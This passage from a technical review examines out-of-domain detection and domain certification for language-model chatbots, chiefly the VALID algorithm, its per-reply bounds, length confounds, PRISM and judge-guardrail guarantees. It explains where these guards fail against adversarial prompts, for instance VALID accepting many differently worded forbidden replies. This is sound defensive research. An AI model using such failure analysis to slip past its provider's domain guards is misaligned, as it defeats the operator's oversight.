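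The first three scores are Saghir's adaptations of other groups' methods. CED-1C compares distances to reference examples, and Input-TV measures how unevenly a text's distance from the in-domain average changes from layer to layer. Input-D²H combines the spread of a text's token vectors with their movement between layers. On spam, its result fell from an apparently good 0.919 to 0.530, which is close to chance. The fourth score, Saghir's own, is the Mahalanobis distance of nine features that summarise how the vectors change through the layers, and its result on spam barely changed.

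Matching by length changes which texts are compared, so the fall in performance can't be attributed to length alone. Before matching, the spam messages were on average 2.34 times as long as the ordinary ones, and the trajectory analysis kept only 30% of the spam data, with 59 messages per class. CED-1C and the trajectory radius still performed well after matching, so some detectable differences remained.

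Saghir tested feature scores and a few scores from a single model's predictions, not likelihood ratios, so the results don't show that a likelihood ratio would collapse in the same way. But they do bear on why Llama-7B's total likelihood achieved an AUROC of 0.960 on text-message spam. On length-matched messages from the same collection, Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.298, meaning that spam was usually easier to predict per token than ordinary messages. This favours length over misspelling as the explanation for Llama-7B's result, although the models and samples differ.

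Of the experiments described so far, the one on DNA comes closest to testing a ratio at matched length. All its sequences were equally long, and the ratio still beat the likelihood. Janga and Zhan's tests of Binoculars also held length fixed, but the task was to recognise machine-written text. Neither experiment shows how much a pretrained general model helps to separate topics in ordinary prose of equal length.

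### Useful features with reversed rankings

On toxic chat and hate speech, matching left the trajectory radius below 0.5. Saghir then trained a simple classifier on labelled examples, using the same nine features. On held-out, length-matched texts it reached 0.656 for toxic chat and 0.644 for hate speech, while the distance scored 0.457 and 0.444. The features carried information about the classes, but the distance turned it into the wrong ranking. (The uncertainty interval for the distance on toxic chat includes 0.5, and the one for hate speech doesn't.)

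The explanation lies in an identity about squared distances. For any group of texts,

mean squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

An outside group can have a centre farther from the in-domain centre and still have members that are closer to it on average, if its spread is small enough. In one dimension, an in-domain group centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean squared distance from 0 of 1. For an outside group centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Saghir found this pattern in the hate speech. Compared with ordinary tweets, its more distant centre added 0.38 to the mean squared distance, and its smaller spread subtracted 2.08.

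This is the likelihood paradox in feature space, since a Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a normal log-density. To test the explanation, Saghir moved the out-of-domain feature points away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC on hate speech from 0.444 to 0.545. On spam, where the out-of-domain group had the larger spread, equalising the spreads lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment helps diagnose the problem but can't fix it, because it requires knowing which texts are out of domain.

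Rankings were also reversed in two further tests whose features and direction were fixed beforehand, with scores of 0.467 for toxic online comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. In ten other datasets, however, five results were above chance and five were inconclusive.

Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance did better when the outside text differed in topic or intent. Using Qwen3-0.6B's final-layer vectors, with word counts matched and no class labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.904 for sports news against world news, 0.921 on ROSTD and 0.806 on SNIPS. It reached only 0.668 on CLINC150 and 0.573 on Banking77, where Lin and Gu's nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.975 and 0.927. Lin and Gu trained their encoder on the class labels, which probably explains much of the gap, but the tests also used different samples and treated length differently.

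### Controls for a sound evaluation

The simplest control is to score every text by its token count alone and report the AUROC. If that is 0.95 on some pair of datasets, a detector's AUROC of 0.97 on the same pair is little evidence that it detects more than length. Experimenters can then report results before and after length matching, along with the number of texts that remain. Matching is impractical when the lengths hardly overlap, as with newsgroup posts and image captions. Cutting the posts to caption length would allow a comparison, but only using the openings of the posts.

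A test of a likelihood ratio should also include the in-domain model's likelihood alone on the same texts. If the texts are all the same length, any difference between the two scores comes from the general model. If their lengths vary, the experimenter needs both the total and the per-token average of each score to separate the effect of the general model from that of averaging.

The experimenter must fix the direction of the score before looking at the test labels. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556, so choosing the better direction afterwards guarantees a result of at least 0.5. Saghir notes that this measures how separable the classes are, not how well the detector works. Choosing the direction on separate labelled data is legitimate, but the detector has then learned from outside examples. This is also true if the experimenter tunes a noise rate or a weight such as α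 on outside text, especially text from the same source as the test.

Results for new classes and new styles belong in separate rows, since one average can hide a failure on either. For reference, Arora and colleagues include a classifier that uses only word counts but trains on both classes. It scored 1.000 on IMDB against Yelp, where perplexity scored 0.779, so the words contained far more evidence than perplexity used. On the news classes it scored 0.720, below the detector based on classifier confidence, so its score isn't a strict upper limit.

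Matched samples can be small, so the results need uncertainty intervals, and each resample of the texts has to be matched again. Saghir's held-out jailbreak test kept 18 texts per class. Its AUROC was 0.657, with a 95% interval from 0.488 to 0.853, which includes both chance and fairly good performance.

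## Guarantees that hold for every prompt

Benchmark error rates describe texts that an experimenter collected. A user who wants tax advice from the medical chatbot can send any prompt, including one unlike any text in the benchmark. Emde and colleagues use the length-normalised ratio to limit how likely a system is to give any particular reply, and the limit holds for every prompt.

### The VALID algorithm and its bound

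Their algorithm is called VALID, for "Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal". The general model p writes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x, and VALID accepts it if

log₂ [ p(y | x) / q(y) ] ≤ kN

The boundary grows with N because the scores of both classes rise with length. If the reply fails the test, VALID discards it and the general model generates another. VALID abstains after T failures.

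The theorem states that for every prompt x and every reply y,

probability that VALID returns y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · q(y)

The proof starts with the probability that VALID returns y on a single try. If y fails the test for this prompt, VALID never returns it, so the probability is zero. If y passes, the general model generates it with probability p(y | x), which is by definition at most 2^(kN) · q(y). Since VALID makes at most T tries, it returns y with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · q(y).

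The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the in-domain model never receives it. If it did, the bound would contain q(y | x), and a guarantee for every prompt would need the largest value of q(y | x) over all prompts, which nobody can compute.

Suppose the in-domain model gives each token of a 20-token tax reply a probability of 2⁻⁹, so q(y) = 2⁻¹⁸⁰. With k = 5.35 bits and T = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁷ · 2⁻¹⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁷³, or about 10⁻²². After a plain question about tax, the general model might give this reply a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The score is then 140 bits, above the boundary of 107, so VALID rejects the reply. After some other prompt, the probability might be only 2⁻⁸⁰. The score would then be 100 bits and VALID would accept the reply, but the general model would almost never generate it.

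Emde and colleagues write "log" without a base. Their proof turns a log ratio of at most kN into a factor of 2^(kN), which is correct only for base 2, so k is in bits per token. Standard software returns natural logarithms. A provider who used those with k = 5.35 would in effect be using k = 7.72 bits, and the bound in the example would be about 2⁻²⁶ instead of 2⁻⁷³.

The inequality holds even if the in-domain model is poor and the general model will discuss any topic. However, the p in the test must be the probability with which the system actually draws the reply, including any adjustment that makes its choices less random. In the extreme case, the system always picks the most likely token, so it writes its reply with probability 1, and the test becomes a limit on the in-domain model's perplexity. Emde and colleagues sampled from the unadjusted probabilities in their three main set-ups.

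### Atomic and domain certificates

A system has an *atomic certificate* of ε_y for a reply y if no prompt makes it return y with a probability above ε_y. It has a *domain certificate* of ε for a set of forbidden replies F if it has an atomic certificate of ε or less for every reply in F.

The provider decides what belongs in F. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would want to extract the reply and whether it could harm users, the provider or others. "The sky is blue", repeated several times, is not medical, but the provider can leave it out of F because nobody has a reason to extract it and it does no harm. Instructions for tax fraud belong in F. A love poem may too, because many users might ask for one and the provider would pay for the computation.

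Nobody can list all of F, so Emde and colleagues calculate the bound for each reply in a finite dataset of out-of-domain text and take the largest. On their project page, they describe a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ as holding "on a finite set of out-of-domain responses".

With h for the average number of bits per token that the reply costs the in-domain model, the bound is

T · 2^( N(k − h) )

The certificate depends only on the reply's length and its in-domain perplexity. The general model's probability affects which replies VALID accepts after a given prompt, but it does not appear in the bound. At equal length, the certificate therefore ranks replies as a likelihood-only detector would. If the methotrexate sentence and the tax sentence have the same number of tokens, the methotrexate sentence gets the tighter bound, although its log-likelihood ratio is far lower. With k = 5.35 and T = 1, the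 bound is below 1 only for replies with an in-domain perplexity above about 41.

### Three set-ups

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains, training each in-domain model from scratch.

| Domain | General model | In-domain model | Outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), fine-tuned on the plays | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, passage pairs and Bible text |
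| Computer science news | Gemma 2 (2 billion), fine-tuned on the news | 109.3 million | Other newsgroups, plus the outside text for Shakespeare |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | Llama 3 (8 billion) | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions from SQuAD |

To eliminate some clues unrelated to content, they removed the capitals from speakers' names in the plays and used a language model to strip stray symbols and odd line breaks from the newsgroup posts. They chose the Bible because its language is close to Shakespeare's.

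With k set to reject 10% of in-domain texts, 95% of the out-of-domain texts in each set-up had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In-domain texts generally had looser certificates, which is desirable because a tight bound on a good medical answer would make the model less useful.

VALID keeps a larger model's answers and uses a small in-domain model only to check them. Letting the small model answer by itself would be a simpler way to keep a system on topic. Emde and colleagues tested this on an artificial task, in which a model had to write a string of characters and then sort it. A small model trained only on that task produced a valid sequence 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger model trained on several tasks.

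### The constriction ratio

A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ is an improvement only if the general model alone could exceed it. Emde and colleagues therefore divide the smallest provable bound for the general model by the bound for VALID and call the result the constriction ratio. Since the only provable bound for the general model is 1, they substitute its probability of writing the reply after the ordinary prompt in the dataset:

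constriction ratio = p(y | x) / [ T · 2^(kN) · q(y) ]

Some other prompt may make the reply more likely, so this understates the improvement. In the medical set-up, at a false rejection rate of 10%, the ratio was above 10⁶·³ for 99% of outside answers, and the median was about 10²⁴.

These numbers look less surprising after taking logarithms. With T = 1,

log₂ (constriction ratio) = score − kN

which is the distance between the reply's score and the decision boundary. A ratio of 10⁶·³ means that the reply scored 21 bits above the boundary. A ratio above 1 means that VALID rejects the reply after its ordinary prompt, and a ratio below 1 means that VALID accepts it. The constriction ratio therefore restates how well the detector works on those texts and isn't separate evidence for the guarantee.

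The same identity gives less favourable results for replies that the general model wrote itself. Emde and colleagues report constriction ratios for such replies to questions outside the domain, at several false rejection rates. The last column follows from the identity.

| False rejections | Constriction ratio, 10th percentile | Median | Outside replies that VALID accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | More than half |
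| 5% | 10⁻⁴² | 10¹⁸ | Between 10% and 50% |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ | Between 10% and 50% |
| 20% | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ | Fewer than 10% |

On reference answers from the datasets, VALID rejected 99% of outside answers with a 1% false rejection rate. On generated replies, at the same false rejection rate, it accepts more than half of the outside replies. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot, where a constant cut-off per token separated generated medical replies from non-medical ones. The table may include longer or more varied replies than the plot, since ratios this extreme require scores hundreds of bits from the boundary.

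A larger in-domain model helped only up to a point. At 10% false rejections, the median ratio was 10²⁴ with 27 million parameters, 10³⁵ with 60 million and 10³³ with 184 million. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest model had begun to overfit its limited training data.

### Why short answers weaken the certificates

In the formula T · 2^(N(k − h)), the length N multiplies the gap between k and h. For text that has 9 bits per token under the in-domain model, with k = 5.35 and T = 1, the bounds are as follows.

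| Tokens N | Bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |

A domain certificate uses the largest bound in the dataset, so one short reply can determine it. Suppose a provider wants ε = 10⁻⁵ and out-of-domain replies have a surprisal of 7 bits per token under the in-domain model. A 20-token reply allows k to be as high as 6.2 bits, but a 5-token reply limits it to 3.7, and this lower limit applies to medical replies of every length. Emde and colleagues focused on replies of at least 10 tokens, which also excludes the weakest certificates.

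Length also made the two classes harder to separate in the medical set-up, where the outside answers were much shorter than the medical ones. Emde and colleagues resampled both groups so that they had the same distribution of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens. The certificates became tighter for outside answers and looser for medical answers, and the two groups overlapped much less. Resampling is a useful check on the comparison, but the provider of a real chatbot can't resample its users' questions, and some replies will be short.

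### Detection against certification

A lower k tightens every certificate but also rejects more good replies. The k that best classified the reference answers, 5.35 bits, gave a median constriction ratio of 10¹⁹.

A provider with a risk limit would instead choose ε first, then find the k at which the largest bound in the outside dataset equals ε. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and a single try, VALID falsely rejected 15% of medical answers.

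Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The general model chooses an answer, and VALID separately checks the benchmark's own explanation. An item counts only if the choice is correct and VALID accepts the explanation.

| Certificate ε | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

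The scoring does not test whether the general model would write an explanation that VALID accepts, so a chatbot's results could be better or worse than these figures.

On medical and related questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the score was 37.1% at ε = 1 and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A certificate of ε = 1 guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1, yet VALID already rejected many correct answers at that setting. Emde and colleagues attribute this to many MMLU answers being unlike the PubMedQA data the model was trained on, and they expect that training it on questions similar to those in MMLU would help.

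On MMLU, a score of 37% corresponds to a median constriction ratio of 10²⁰ on outside answers. Since k = 5.35 gave a ratio of 10¹⁹ and raising k lowers the ratio, ε = 1 probably corresponds to a k slightly below 5.35. If so, the domain certificate is already uninformative at the setting that classifies best, even though most individual replies still have tight bounds.

Allowing more tries recovers some of the lost answers, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of tries, T. With T = 5 and k above 2, false rejections fell by about half. If every medical question had the same 15% chance of rejection on each try, five tries would have reduced false rejections to 0.008%. So the rejections must be concentrated on questions where nearly every try fails.

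### One reply or the whole set

Emde and colleagues illustrate a domain certificate with a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one out-of-domain reply per year. They recommend a limit ε of about 10⁻⁹ on the probability of any particular out-of-domain reply. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so a single reply at that limit would appear about once every three years. But the limit applies to each reply separately, so ten thousand different out-of-domain replies, each at the limit, could together appear more than 3,000 times a year.

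This gap is very large for long replies, because a model that can phrase an answer in many ways gives each particular long string a tiny probability. An unguarded general model that averages 2 bits per token gives a particular 100-token reply a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰, far below what a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ requires. Yet it may still answer every tax question it receives, with different wording each time.

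A guarantee about the whole set needs a sum. For forbidden replies of N tokens, adding up the atomic bounds gives

T · 2^(kN) · q(F_N)

where q(F_N) is the total probability that the in-domain model gives to all of them. Emde and colleagues write down the general form of this sum and call it intractable, because the set is too large to list and too vague to define precisely. The size of the factor 2^(kN) shows a further difficulty. With N = 20, k = 5.35 and T = 1, the sum is below 1 only if q(F₂₀) is below 2⁻¹⁰⁷, or about 6 × 10⁻³³. No experiment could confirm that. If the in-domain model wrote a million replies and none was forbidden, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

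The drift formula helps to show when the sum becomes vacuous. Suppose that the forbidden replies come from a source P with an entropy of h(P) bits per token. It has roughly 2^(N·h(P)) typical replies of N tokens, and the in-domain model gives each a probability of about 2^(−N·H(P, q)). Since the cross-entropy H(P, q) is the entropy plus the divergence D(P‖q), the entropy cancels from the sum, which is about

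T · 2^( N(k − D(P‖q)) )

So the sum is informative for this source only if the divergence exceeds k, but the bound on a typical single reply is informative if the cross-entropy, which is much larger, exceeds k.

The earlier 20-token tax replies have a cross-entropy of 9 bits per token. If their entropy is 2 bits per token, the divergence is 7 and the sum is 2⁻³³. If their entropy is 4 bits per token, the divergence is 5 and the sum is 2⁷ = 128, which doesn't limit a probability because it is greater than 1.

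The second result can reflect a real failure. If the general model answers some prompt by choosing evenly among 2⁸⁰ tax replies, each reply has a score of −80 + 180 = 100 bits. This is below the boundary of 107, so VALID accepts all of them. The system then gives tax advice every time it receives that prompt, even though each reply's probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ is within its certified limit of 2⁻⁷³.

With one try, the chance of a forbidden reply to a given prompt is the chance that the general model writes a forbidden reply that scores kN or less. This equals the detector's miss rate for that prompt multiplied by how often the general model goes off topic. The theorem limits how much each forbidden reply adds to this chance, but there can be so many such replies that the total is still large.

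A fixed threshold of t bits would allow a better guarantee. The factor 2ᵗ is then the same for replies of all lengths, so the chance of any forbidden reply is at most T · 2ᵗ · q(F). With t = 10, T = 1 and q(F) = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.1% for every prompt. But a fixed threshold rejects nearly all long replies when in-domain scores drift upwards, as they do here. VALID accepts long medical answers because its boundary grows with length, but this growth also prevents a useful bound on the whole set of forbidden replies. A more accurate in-domain model would reduce this problem by lowering the in-domain drift and therefore the k that a provider needs.

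Another option is to ignore the general model's probability and reject every reply whose in-domain perplexity exceeds a limit. This guarantees that no prompt can produce any reply above the limit. However, it brings back the likelihood detector's weaknesses, such as rejecting sound medical answers full of rare drug names.

The bound on single replies is better suited to copyright, where the harm can lie in reproducing one particular passage. Emde and colleagues adapted their method from work by Vyas and colleagues on that problem. A provider worried about a known confidential document has a similar problem. Tax advice is different, because countless wordings would serve a user equally well.

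### Context, meaning and cost

The in-domain model scores answers without the prompt, so VALID cannot reject an answer that is out-of-domain only because of its question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." The answer suits a question about how often a tax report is due, but q(y) is the same when the user asks how often to shower. They suggest training the general model to restate the subject in its answer. The longer answers would also have tighter certificates.

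VALID is also limited because its in-domain model captures meaning poorly. The model may give similar probabilities to two sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings, so VALID could accept a medical reply that recommends the wrong dose. Emde and colleagues present VALID as a way to keep a model on topic and doubt that it could make the model's answers agree with the provider's values.

The bound limits what an adversary can achieve but does not rule out success.

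VALID also adds computation, since the general model may have to write up to T replies and the in-domain model has to score each one. Scoring takes little computation when the in-domain model is small, and training the medical one took about two hours on eight H100 processors. The test needs the complete reply, so a chatbot that normally displays its answer word by word would have to withhold the text until the reply is finished. The provider also needs the general model's token probabilities, which are not available for every hosted model.

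### Pretrained models as the in-domain model

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, argue that a model trained from scratch on a narrow domain generalises poorly, especially when the provider has little data. Their method, PRISM, fine-tunes a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical ones. The general model is again the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

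Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried four training objectives. The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of outside answers. Two others are preference methods, which use a reference model to keep the training from going too far. The fourth turns the model into a classifier that gives the whole reply a single score. They report that gradient ascent and the classifier rejected outside text better than VALID and gave tighter bounds across eight test conditions.

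Gradient ascent can lower the probability of its outside training examples without limit, which also lowers the certificate of similar text. The lost probability moves to other text, which may include outside text missing from those examples. Bounds measured on text like the training examples could therefore become much tighter without the system being any safer against unforeseen requests.

The theorem's proof uses only the condition for acceptance, so it still works if we replace q(y) with any positive function of the reply that doesn't depend on the prompt. But a classifier's score isn't a probability, so its values over all replies may add up to more than 1. An argument that sums over the forbidden set then can't use the bound that q(y) provides.

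PRISM also lacks a practical advantage of VALID, which needs no outside examples for training. Zhang, Qian and colleagues point out that outside text is easy to collect, and they took theirs from encyclopedia questions, real conversations with ChatGPT and synthetic chats. They chose the threshold on held-out text from the same three sources, so it is tuned to outside text of those kinds.

### Guarantees for a distribution of prompts

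Other recent guarantees cover a whole class of errors, but only for prompts like those in a test sample. They apply to language models used to judge whether a message or reply is acceptable.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on the share of attacks that a judge misses. The guarantee assumes that future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration data. For example, a judge that catches all of 300 randomly drawn attacks has a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, however many different wordings the attacks use. The guarantee may no longer hold if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge changes, and it does not cover an adversary who adapts to the system.

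*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only for one combination of text generator, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. The distribution may contain attempts to get past a model's refusals, and one of the paper's certified datasets consists of them. If any part of the combination changes, the provider has to recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution.

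For the medical chatbot, such a guarantee could limit how often the system gives tax advice, as long as its users resemble last month's. VALID's theorem still applies when the users change, but it limits only how often the system gives any one exact reply.
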